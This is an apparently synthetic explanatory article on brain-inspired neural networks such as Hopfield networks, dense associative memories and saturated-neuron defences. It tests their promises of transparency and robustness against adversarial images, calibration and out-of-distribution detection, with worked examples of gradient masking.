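# Brain-inspired neural networks that promised transparency and reliability, and how the promises held up

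## The claims and how they can be tested

Brain-inspired neural networks are artificial neural networks whose structure or learning rule follows some finding or theory about the brain more closely than standard practice does. Engineers have built them since the 1980s for many reasons, including low energy use and scientific curiosity. Several of the designs also came with a promise that people would be able to see how the network reached its answers, or that it would keep giving right answers when somebody altered the input. Each promise covers several separate properties, and success on one property is weak evidence for the rest.

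Hopfield networks, which the physicist John Hopfield introduced in 1982, store memories as low points of an energy function, which assigns a single number to each state of the network. They were attractive because mathematics could predict where the network would settle. Capsule networks group neurons so that each group represents one object or part and its position, and their designers expected people to be able to interpret the parts and the networks to recognize objects reliably from new viewpoints. Spiking networks send brief pulses, as nerve cells do, and advocates have claimed that people can interpret the pulses and that the pulses make attacks less effective. Energy-based models learn to assign low energy to plausible inputs or answers, which was supposed to make their confidence match their accuracy and help them detect unusual data. In predictive coding networks, each layer predicts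 the activity of another and passes on the error, which should show where mistakes arise. The newest designs range from driving controllers with a few neurons to language models, and their makers say that a person can inspect the individual neurons and connections.

### Ordinary networks and why people call them black boxes

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic. Each artificial neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and an offset, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, often one that turns negative values into zero. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x holds the inputs, W the weights, b the offsets and f the curve. An image classifier starts from pixel values and ends with one score per class. A final formula, the softmax, turns the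 scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the largest is the network's confidence.

Training starts with random weights and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on labelled examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts each weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, until the network is a working classifier.

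Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient. After a forward run, it works from the output back towards the input, using the chain rule of calculus. Suppose a neuron feeds two others through weights of 2 and −1, and the loss rises at rates of 0.3 and 0.1 with their respective inputs. Then the loss rises at a rate of 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5 with the first neuron's output. Repeating this step through all the layers gives the whole gradient in one backward pass. Attackers rely on the fact that the pass can continue to the pixels, which shows which small changes to an image would raise the loss most.

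Brains probably do not learn by backpropagation. *NetworkFF* (2025) points out that researchers have no confirmed mechanism by which the cortex would send error derivatives backwards. Neural wiring is also full of loops, whereas backpropagation works through an ordered stack of layers. But a network can be brain-inspired and still use backpropagation. *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) separates designs that borrow the brain's architecture, such as spiking neurons or sparse wiring, from designs that keep a standard architecture and borrow a learning rule. When engineers train a borrowed architecture by backpropagation, a good result is evidence only about the architecture.

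Anyone with a trained network's file can print every weight, but the weights are a very long list of unlabeled numbers, which is why *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) could still write that deep networks "largely remain 'black boxes'". One response is post-hoc interpretation, which uses separate tools to explain an ordinary network after training. The other is to make the network interpretable by design, so that people can read its internal parts without such tools. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has urged this approach for high-stakes decisions. Most promises that brain-inspired networks would be understandable are promises of interpretability by design.

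### Three senses of transparency

Claims that people can understand a network often don't specify what those people should then be able to do. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for calling models interpretable without defining the word, and he distinguished three senses of transparency. *Simulatability* means that a person can use the input and the weights to work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation has its own intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree stands for patients above a certain blood pressure. *Algorithmic transparency*, as Lipton defines it, concerns the learning process. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem.

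Later definitions of algorithmic transparency concern how a model operates rather than how it is trained. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as understanding the procedure by which a model generates its output. Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar stored case and copies its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise requires an open mathematical process from input to output. This standard is much easier to meet. Read loosely, it admits any network with published code, including those commonly called black boxes. The claim is worth making only if we also understand something about what the procedure achieves, for instance through a proof of where it settles.

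A very small network is enough to show that a procedure can be understood without its parts being meaningful. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a logistic regression, in effect a network with a single neuron, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The images are 28 by 28 pixels, so the neuron has 784 weights. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. It made mistakes on only 1.6% of the images, but a human observer would not readily connect a picture of the weights' signs with the difference between a 3 and a 7. Each weight can be loosely labelled by the digit that ink at its pixel counts towards, but that label does not describe the shape of a 7.

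A person with a calculator could simulate that network in an afternoon, in the sense of doing its 784 multiplications. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) states that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent too. This is true if simulating a model means understanding it as a whole, but not if it only means completing the calculations. Lipton observed that a long rule list or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. By the same reasoning, a tiny brain-inspired network may be readable because of its size, and an ordinary network of the same size may be just as readable.

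Lipton also remarked that humans have none of the three forms of transparency, so resemblance to the brain is not by itself a reason to expect a readable network. If a brain-inspired network is readable, a particular feature of its design must be the cause, and a test can target that feature.

### Four senses of reliability

Simply rotating or shifting a picture can fool an image classifier. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. They tried 775 combinations on each image and counted the network as wrong if any of them caused a mistake. By this worst-case measure, accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on handwritten digits, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).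 Random movements reduced accuracy far less. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) reports the effects of both random and worst-case shifts of one pixel. With ResNet-50, a common image network, a random shift changed the predicted label of 5.5% of images, while an adversary choosing the shift could change 13.6%. For DINOv2, a newer model with far more training data, the figures were 2.4% and 6.6%.

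Shifman and Weiss also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee against shifts in which pixels leaving one edge of the image reappear at the other. The guarantee did not cover realistic shifts, which bring a new part of the scene into view. With a one-pixel shift of this kind, an adversary could still change the label of 2.7% of images. The ordinary networks did worse, but the result is a reason to check exactly which alterations a robust design covers.

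An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a network gets it wrong. "Slightly" usually means that no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. To fool the classifier of 3s and 7s, the attacker changes each pixel by ε, using the sign of its weight to choose the direction that moves the sum toward the wrong answer. Each change is small, but all 784 move the sum the same way. With ε at a quarter of the range from white to black, the sum moves by 0.25 × 784 = 196 times the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read the digits. This was a white-box attack, one that uses full knowledge of the network, and for such a simple network the attacker can calculate the most damaging change exactly. The classifier's transparency gave no protection and, if anything,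 made the attack easier.

Finding adversarial examples for a deep network takes a search instead of a formula. The attacker takes many small steps along the gradient with respect to the pixels and pulls the image back whenever it moves more than ε from the original. The share of test images that the network still classifies correctly is its robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ordinary network that classified 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but 0% under attack, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 8 on the usual scale of 255. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack with the same limit. It was built with adversarial training, which puts adversarial examples into the training data. A brain-inspired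 network with 30% robust accuracy would be more robust than the undefended network but far less robust than the defended one. Engstrom and colleagues found that resistance to pixel changes is largely independent of resistance to rotations and shifts.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which about 80 should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. If only 65 of those 100 predictions were right, their bin would have a gap of 0.15. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was markedly overconfident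 where an old five-layer one was not, and that rescaling the scores with one number, fitted on held-out data, fixed most of the problem on most datasets. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some families of ordinary networks were by then both highly accurate and well calibrated. Comparing a new design's calibration with that of an uncorrected network from 2017 is therefore a weak test.

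The remaining sense is recognizing unfamiliar inputs, which belong to none of the classes a network knows. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this kind of overconfidence persists. Researchers score a detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one; 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. Using the classifier's confidence alone to detect the noise still worked fairly well, scoring 90%, because confidence on real digits was usually even higher. The difficulty depends on which unfamiliar inputs are used.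 In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) separate near cases, such as photographs of objects outside the known classes, from far cases, such as textures or printed numbers, which are easier to detect.

Detection scores are also easy to inflate. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors using some unfamiliar images, then tested them on datasets left out of the fitting. On CIFAR-100, the hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, one detector scored 94.51 on new images from a dataset used in the fitting and 74.70 on a dataset left out of it. An untuned detector scored 80.84. Most of the apparent gain came from recognizing a particular dataset, so a claim that a detector can identify unfamiliar images needs to be tested on datasets that weren't used to build it.

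### What counts as a test

The simplest test is to repeat the original experiment from several random starting points, because two training runs of the same design can end with different scores. This shows whether the result is reproducible, but not whether the brain-like part of the design produced it.

Testing such a claim requires a matched baseline, an ordinary network of similar size, training and accuracy. The choice of baseline can change a result considerably. Bunzel found that the clean accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models was on average 12.0 points lower than that of the best ordinary model on record, but only 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a related architecture. More than a third of the apparent loss therefore came from comparing unlike networks. Even this matching was rough, because about half of the matches across all the benchmarks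 used a related architecture when no figure existed for the exact one.

An ablation removes one component and measures what the system loses. In *Dual-axis attribution of zebrafish tectal microcircuits for energy-efficient and robust neurocomputing* (2026), the researchers removed substructures from a spiking network based on the zebrafish brain to find out what each one did, then applied the principles to an ordinary network. Such an ablation can show that a component matters within its own system, but not that an ordinary component of the same size would have done worse. The researchers write that they would need baselines with matching parameter counts before claiming that their architecture is generally superior. They tested the ordinary network's robustness only against random noise on CIFAR-10, which is much weaker than an attack.

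Claims that a network resists attack need to be tested by an attacker who knows its design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how it works. Adaptive attacks are especially important for unusual architectures, where a standard attack may fail only because it lacks a usable gradient, a problem researchers call gradient masking. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, almost all of which their designers had already tested with some adaptive attack. All thirteen lost much of their claimed accuracy, and most added no robustness. No single attack strategy would have worked on every defence, so a good score against a standard set of attacks is only preliminary evidence of robustness. Measured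 robust accuracy is an upper limit, which a better attack can lower.

The direct way to find out whether people can use an explanation is to test it with them. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did this for mathematical formulas. The researchers measured simulatability by how often people chose the right output in a multiple-choice survey, and decomposability by whether they could answer questions about a formula's behaviour as one variable moved through a range.

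Work on brain-inspired networks often relies on less direct evidence. In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) present small recurrent networks that keep a car in its lane. They judge the networks' interpretability by how closely neural activity follows the road and by saliency maps, which mark the parts of the camera image that most affect the output. They also measure how stable the maps are, which is sensible because Lipton had warned that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map. But saliency maps are applied after training and work on ordinary networks too, and none of these measures involves people trying to interpret the network. A more direct test would be to show people the neurons' activity, ask them to predict the next turn of the steering wheel, and do the same with an ordinary network of the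 same size.

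## Hopfield networks, from 1982 to the link with attention

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether a large collection of simple neurons could compute something useful without anyone designing a circuit for it. His test case was associative memory, which retrieves a whole stored item from part of it. For example, given only "& Wannier, (1941)", the system should return the full stored reference to a 1941 physics article by Kramers and Wannier, ideally even if the name is misspelled. Researchers had already developed associative memories from model neurons by the early 1970s (Dehghani, 2026, *Memory as an Energy Landscape*). Hopfield combined these ideas with an energy function, which he used to prove that the network settles.

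### The energy and why it cannot rise

Each neuron i has a state sᵢ of +1 or −1. (Hopfield's paper uses 1 and 0, but +1 and −1 make the arithmetic simpler.) A weight wᵢⱼ connects each pair of neurons i and j, with the same value in both directions, and no neuron connects to itself. Storing a pattern adds to each weight the product of the pattern's entries for its two neurons, so the weight rises by 1 if the entries match and falls by 1 if they differ. This rule, which needs no backpropagation, is called Hebbian after Donald Hebb, who linked lasting changes in a connection to the joint activity of its two neurons.

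Recall starts from a cue, such as a damaged pattern. The network picks one neuron, adds up its weighted inputs hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ, and sets the neuron to +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. A sum of zero changes nothing. Then it picks another neuron. The energy of a state is

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all i and j that differ, and the half corrects for counting each pair twice. Because the weights are symmetric, all the terms that involve neuron i add up to −sᵢhᵢ. Flipping the neuron reverses the sign of this part, so the energy changes by 2sᵢhᵢ, where sᵢ is the state before the flip. But a neuron flips only when sᵢ and hᵢ have opposite signs, which makes the change negative. Every flip therefore lowers the energy, and since there are finitely many states, the flipping must stop.

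The proof depends on the neurons updating one at a time. If two neurons share a negative weight, both start at +1 and both update at once, they will flip to −1 together, then back, forever. The proof also depends on symmetric weights, which real synapses generally lack. Within these limits, the network has a useful kind of algorithmic transparency, because a person can follow the procedure and also prove something about where it leads.

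### A network of four neurons

A network of four neurons can store the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1). Neurons 1 and 3 have the same value, as do 2 and 4, so these two pairs get a weight of +1, and the other four pairs get −1. In the stored pattern, wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ is +1 for each of the six pairs, so the energy is −6.

Now start from (−1, −1, +1, −1), where the first entry is wrong. The three pairs that include neuron 1 contribute −1 each and the other three +1, so the energy is 0. Neuron 1 receives (−1)(−1) + (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) = 3 and flips to +1. The energy drops by 6 and the memory is back. No other neuron would flip from this state, so the order of updates makes no difference. The full list of sixteen states is short:

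| Entries that differ from the stored pattern | Number of states | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −6 |

The last row is the inverted pattern, (−1, +1, −1, +1). Nobody stored it, but it is exactly as stable as the memory, because reversing the signs of two entries leaves their product unchanged. For the same reason, storing the inverted pattern would have produced the same weights, so even someone who knew every weight and the energy of every state could not tell which of the two was the memory. The energy of a starting state also does not determine where the network ends up. From (−1, +1, +1, −1), which has two wrong entries, the network reaches the memory if neuron 1 updates first and the inverted pattern if neuron 3 does.

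With a single stored pattern, each weight shows whether two neurons agree or disagree in that pattern. With more patterns, the weights can no longer be read this way. With two, a weight of 0 means only that the patterns conflict over that pair, and with dozens, each weight is a sum of dozens of products. As Dehghani puts it, "No single coupling contains a readable copy". A person who has a separate list of the patterns can still compute the overlap of the current state with each one by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. The overlap mₖ with pattern k equals the number of neurons N for a perfect match and is close to zero for an unrelated pattern. Apart from a constant, the energy is −½ Σ mₖ².

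### Capacity and spurious states

Near a stored pattern, each neuron's input consists of a signal from that pattern and crosstalk from all the others. Hopfield measured the effect with random patterns in a network of 100 neurons. Five patterns were almost always stable. With fifteen, about half settled within a few errors of the original, and the rest drifted to quite different states. He put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per neuron. The physicists Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky later derived the now commonly quoted figure of about 0.138 for very large networks and random, unrelated patterns.

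The collapse at this limit comes from feedback. If crosstalk acted as independent noise, only about 0.4% of neurons would be in the wrong state at a load of 0.138, by Dehghani's formula. But each wrong neuron adds to the noise that the others receive, and beyond the limit no state close to the memory remains stable. The 0.138 limit allows a small share of wrong entries. By that standard, a network of 100 neurons can hold about 14 patterns, but it can hold only about 11 if every entry must be right. Similar patterns can fail at lower loads. When Hopfield stored eight patterns in 100 neurons, two that differed in 30 places usually both survived, while two that differed in 10 often merged.

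He also started 30-neuron networks with five stored patterns from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its inverse, 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning", known as spurious states. Some spurious states are mixtures of memories. For example, a state in which each neuron takes the majority value from three stored patterns matches each pattern at about three-quarters of the neurons and can be stable. The convergence proof applies to spurious states as well as memories, so settling is no evidence that the network's answer is right. A mixture has somewhat higher energy than a memory, which could serve as a warning, but an inverted pattern does not. *Hierarchical Prototype Emergence in Modern Hopfield Models* (2026) presents spurious states more favourably, as a way to generate new patterns.

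Hopfield also had an early way to handle unfamiliar inputs. Raising every neuron's threshold makes the network likely to settle with all neurons off when a cue doesn't resemble any memory closely enough, which in effect signals "not recognized".

### Dense associative memories and readable prototypes

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, traced the low capacity to the square in the energy. They replaced it with a steeper function, E = −Σ F(mₖ), for example F(m) = mⁿ, where n = 2 gives the 1982 network. With 100 neurons, a perfect match has an overlap of 100 and an unrelated pattern typically has one of about 10. Squaring makes the match count for 100 times as much as an unrelated pattern, and the fourth power makes it count for 10,000 times as much, so the network can store many more patterns before crosstalk disrupts recall. With N neurons, capacity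 grows in proportion to Nⁿ⁻¹. For 100 neurons and perfect recall, it is about 11 patterns at n = 2, 360 at n = 3 and 7,240 at n = 4. They tested this by storing 2,000 patterns in 100 neurons. Recall failed at n = 2 and n = 3 and was mostly perfect at n = 4. From n = 5 upwards, all 10,000 runs ended in a stored pattern rather than a spurious state.

Krotov and Hopfield's second experiment bears on transparency. To classify the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, they used 784 neurons for the pixels and ten for the classes. The pixels stay fixed, and a single update fills in the classes. The network's 2,000 memories start as random numbers, which backpropagation adjusts until the network classifies well, so they are not stored images and the Hebbian rule plays no part. Krotov and Hopfield also showed that, to a close approximation, this update is the same calculation as an ordinary network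 with one hidden layer. Each memory is a hidden neuron, its pixel entries are the incoming weights, its class entries are the outgoing weights, and the neuron's activation function is the derivative of F. If F is the square with negative overlaps set to zero, this is the standard activation function that turns negative values into zero.

As n increased, the memories changed from features (fragments useful for several digits) to prototypes (blurred versions of whole digits). Krotov and Hopfield drew 25 randomly chosen memories from each of four networks as pictures. None of the pictures looked like digits at n = 2 and n = 3, but many did at n = 20, and at n = 30 most showed a whole digit or a large part of one. At small n, most memories favoured three to five classes, whereas at n = 30 more than 40% favoured exactly one. Also at n = 30, for more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, every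 other memory contributed less than nine-tenths as much to the decision as the leading one. Accuracy remained competitive at n = 20.

This is better evidence of decomposability than most brain-inspired designs have. The comparison is also well matched, because the four networks have the same architecture and number of memories and differ mainly in n, although the researchers tuned the training separately. One can trace most decisions to a single memory and look at it. But the network has only one hidden layer, the dataset is easy, and the pictures work because pixels have a natural arrangement. Krotov and Hopfield noted that other data, such as genomic data, have none, which is why they needed the counts.

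Later work complicates the link between prototypes and a steep energy. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) found prototypes in the classical network with n = 2, where Krotov and Hopfield had seen only features. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) used a dense associative memory as a classifier and called its weights only "mildly interpretable". *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) cites the prototype regime as more resistant to adversarial examples than the feature regime.

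### How a Hopfield update becomes attention

The transformer is the architecture behind current language models. It represents each token, roughly a piece of a word, as a vector, and its attention layers move information between tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token with query q, it computes weights

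pᵢ = softmax(q·kᵢ / √d),

where kᵢ is the key of token i and d is the length of the keys. The output is the weighted average of the values, Σ pᵢvᵢ.

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, arrived at almost the same formula from the other side. They started from a dense associative memory with an exponential F, and let the state q and the stored patterns x₁, x₂, … be vectors of arbitrary numbers. Their energy, apart from constants, is

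E(q) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(β xᵢ·q) + ½ q·q.

The first term is low when q lines up with at least one pattern, and the second stops q from growing without limit. The number β controls how sharply the best match dominates. Differentiating the first term gives −Σ pᵢxᵢ with p = softmax(β xᵢ·q), and differentiating the second gives q. The gradient is therefore q − Σ pᵢxᵢ, and one gradient step of length one leads to

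q_new = Σ pᵢxᵢ.

This step cannot raise the energy. The log term without its minus sign is convex, so it never falls below its tangent at the current state. Replacing the term with this tangent gives an upper bound that equals the energy at the current state, and q_new minimizes that bound. If the stored patterns are the keys and β is 1/√d, one Hopfield update is exactly one attention step in which the values equal the keys.

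To see what β does, let the patterns be (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the state (0.8, 0.2). With β = 10, one update gives about (0.998, 0.002), so the network has retrieved the first pattern. With β = 1, it gives about (0.65, 0.35), and further updates move towards (0.5, 0.5), the average of both patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that a single update comes very close to the stored pattern when that pattern is well separated from the rest. Otherwise the network settles on an average of a group of similar patterns or of all the patterns.

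One condition of the equivalence concerns the values. Ramsauer and colleagues allow them to differ from the keys if each value is a fixed linear function of its key, which ties the value matrix to the key matrix. The extra matrix then just transforms the result of the Hopfield update. Standard transformers leave the two matrices untied, so a value can carry information that its key lacks. The output is still a weighted lookup, but it is no longer guaranteed to lower this energy, as Dehghani notes. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) gives the strictest version of the match, for a single head whose projection matrices are all identity matrices.

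Repeated updates also complicate the comparison. A Hopfield network's stored patterns stay fixed while its state changes, whereas the keys in a transformer's self-attention come from the tokens, so the "stored patterns" change after each layer. Each layer also has its own matrices, so no single energy falls from the first layer to the last. The transformer's stored patterns are the tokens of the current input, so reading them means reading the prompt, while what the model learned in training is in the matrices.

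Ramsauer and colleagues examined how far the equivalence describes trained models by counting how many tokens made up 90% of each head's attention weight in BERT, an early language transformer. Most heads averaged over groups of tokens instead of retrieving one, and many in the lower layers spread their attention over more than half of the input. In *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025), Smart, Bietti and Sengupta trained single attention layers to clean up a noisy vector, given clean examples from the same source. The trained layers took one gradient step on a dense-memory energy with the examples as memories. For these tasks, a single step worked better than repeating the update to a fixed point, because the best guess is usually a weighted average of the examples, not a copy of one. The Hopfield description can therefore fit a trained layer closely even when settling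 on a memory, which Hopfield's proof guarantees, would make the answer worse.

### Whether an energy function makes a network readable

An energy function explains a network's procedure, but whether the network's parts mean anything to a person depends on other choices. If attention is a Hopfield update, and an energy function were enough to make a network's parts understandable, transformers should be fairly easy to read. Yet Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, still describe the mechanisms of language models as opaque. One could reasonably object that real transformers are not a fair test because they break the conditions above, with untied values and many different layers, but smaller cases lead to the same conclusion. Krotov and Hopfield's digit classifier at n = 2 has an energy function and satisfies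 their equivalence, but its memories did not look like anything in particular. Raising n made them readable, though the network had an energy function throughout. In the four-neuron network, complete knowledge of the energy does not identify the memory.

Defenders of the approach can reply that the whole transformer should be built around an energy. *Energy Transformer* (Hoover, Liang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a single block that runs repeatedly until the tokens settle. One part of its energy is low when the tokens' queries match other tokens' keys, and the other, a Hopfield network, is low when each token resembles a learned memory. For the energy to keep falling while the keys change, attention needs a second term that makes each token respond to the queries that match its key, as well as to the keys that match its query. The block also has no separate value matrix, and its feed-forward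 part must use the same weights for input and output. The second term doubles the arithmetic in attention, though the model needs less memory than an ordinary transformer.

Hoover and colleagues trained the network to fill in photographs with half of their patches hidden. Because every token stays in one space, the network's own decoder can turn tokens, updates and learned memories into small images at any step. The images showed attention supplying rough structure early on and the Hopfield part sharpening it later, as intended. This makes the network more transparent, since one can watch the calculation and separate the contributions of its two parts. But the researchers wrote that the memories look similar to what networks trained on images typically learn, so there is little sign that the energy made them more readable than an ordinary network's weights. The network also still made plain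 mistakes, such as failing to fill in both eyes of a white dog.

Later work has applied the idea to language. *NRGPT* (2025) modifies the GPT design so that each pass moves tokens along the gradient of an energy, and it performed about as well as a GPT that applies the same block repeatedly. The energy provably falls only after an initial period and under certain conditions on the step sizes, and relaxing those conditions lets the model learn its own path. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) treats each part of a transformer layer as a single energy step. But for the gated feed-forward layers of modern language models, it calls both the link to associative memory and the guarantees of convergence and capacity "unclear". *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) addresses readability more directly by showing which stored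 prototypes the network retrieved for a test image. For a picture of a ship, these were similar parts of other ships. This is useful, but one can also look up the nearest training images in an ordinary network, so the display needs a matched baseline before the benefit can be attributed to the design.

A feed-forward layer in a transformer resembles Krotov and Hopfield's hidden layer. Each hidden neuron has a key, which determines when it becomes active, and a value, which it then adds to the output. Ye and colleagues compared these stored patterns in ordinary trained language models with the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained afterwards to break a model's activity into more readable pieces. They used five models, eight automatic measures and a manual inspection.

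The built-in memories did nearly as well as the autoencoder. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, simple classifiers that used a few features to detect properties such as sentiment scored 0.827 with the built-in memories and 0.846 with the autoencoder's features. The built-in memories did better on a measure of how often a simple concept gets split among several features, and people found meaningful concepts in both sets almost equally easily. This suggests that many individual memories in an ordinary transformer are partly readable without a special energy function or a network added afterward. But an untrained model with random weights scored 0.798 on the detection test, so most of the apparent readability on that test was present before training.

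## The first brain-inspired defences against adversarial images, 2017–2018

By 2017 the leading explanation of adversarial examples was that artificial neurons add up many tiny changes to their inputs. Nerve cells, by contrast, receive inputs on branching fibres called dendrites, parts of which behave like switches, so only about ten to a hundred inputs can add up before a switch interrupts the sum. A small change has almost no effect on a switch that is firmly on or off. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) tried to protect artificial networks in a similar way. A reply disputing their result appeared the next month.

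### Saturated networks and the reply

Nayebi and Ganguli trained standard networks, without modelling dendrites, and added a penalty that pushes each neuron towards saturation, a flat part of its activation function where the output barely responds to the input. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), for instance, rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Its penalty is the slope of the curve, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is largest in the middle and shrinks towards the ends. For neurons that turn negative sums into zero, the penalty is the output itself, so training pushes the output towards zero.

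They tested three networks on MNIST digits. Two were fully connected, with different activation functions, and the third was convolutional, which means that it applies the same small filters across the whole image. The attack changed every pixel once, by a quarter of the range from white to black, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. These are the shares of attacked images that each network still classified correctly:

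| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, sigmoid | 0% | 81.71% | 94.43% |
| Fully connected, negative sums set to zero | 0.41% | 91.04% | 94.59% |
| Convolutional | 5.62% | 83.83% | 98.45% |

The saturated networks did better than the adversarially trained ones without ever having seen an adversarial example. On clean images, the penalty lowered the second network's accuracy by about three points and that of the other two by less than one. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried searches that adjust the image over many steps. These usually fooled an ordinary network within ten steps but often failed on a saturated one. In several cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, they found no image that worked, and their longest search ran for 30 million steps.

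Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained their own saturated versions of the two fully connected networks. They reproduced the result, with the sigmoid network keeping an accuracy of 96.6% under the one-step attack and the other network 98.0%. But in the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so the attack returned those images unchanged.

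They made the sigmoids less steep while calculating the gradient, which hardly alters the neurons' outputs but gives usable numbers. When they tested the original, steep network on the resulting images, its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. A similar adjustment to the final layer of the other network reduced its accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%. Both reduced accuracies are close to those of undefended networks, so almost all the apparent robustness in these two cases arose because the gradient calculation had failed.

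Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and said they could not be certain about the original networks. They did not test the convolutional network, which had the highest claimed accuracy, or repeat the long searches. The image kept changing during the 30-million-step search, so the gradient cannot have been exactly zero throughout, although rounding errors could still have sent the search in useless directions. The original result might still be defensible, but anyone defending it now needed to provide the evidence.

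### How a slope can vanish while the boundary stays close

A classifier with a single input can show what went wrong. Suppose x is the brightness of a one-pixel image, from 0 to 1, and the network computes σ(g(x − 0.5)), where g sets the steepness. The network classifies the image as "bright" if the result is above one half, so the decision boundary is at x = 0.5 whatever the value of g. An image with x = 0.6 is therefore classified as "bright".

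With g = 10, the output is about 0.73 and the slope is 10 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 2. The slope is positive, so an attacker knows to lower x. With g = 1,000, the output differs from 1 by only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Computers usually keep no more than about 16 significant digits, so they store the output as exactly 1 and calculate the slope as 1,000 × 1 × 0 = 0. An attack that follows the slope therefore leaves x unchanged. But lowering x by slightly more than 0.1 changes the answer in both networks. The attacker can find the direction using the network with g = 10, lower x by 0.25 to 0.35, and fool the network with g = 1,000.

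This is gradient masking. The steep network's exact slope is about 4 × 10⁻⁴¹, tiny but positive, and the one-step attack uses only its sign. A network that was really more robust would have its boundary further away, say at 0.2, and would still output "bright" at 0.35. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) draws the same distinction between moving the boundary away from an image and merely changing the gradient there.

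This changes how to read some of the evidence that Nayebi and Ganguli offered for their networks. When they gradually changed an image of one digit into an image of another, the saturated network's output stayed flat for long stretches, then jumped. They expected the flat stretches to hinder attackers who follow gradients, and they do, but flatness does not show how close the nearest jump is. They also found that the network's internal representations of different digits lay unusually far apart, but if the network's function is steep enough, a small change to the input can move the representation any distance.

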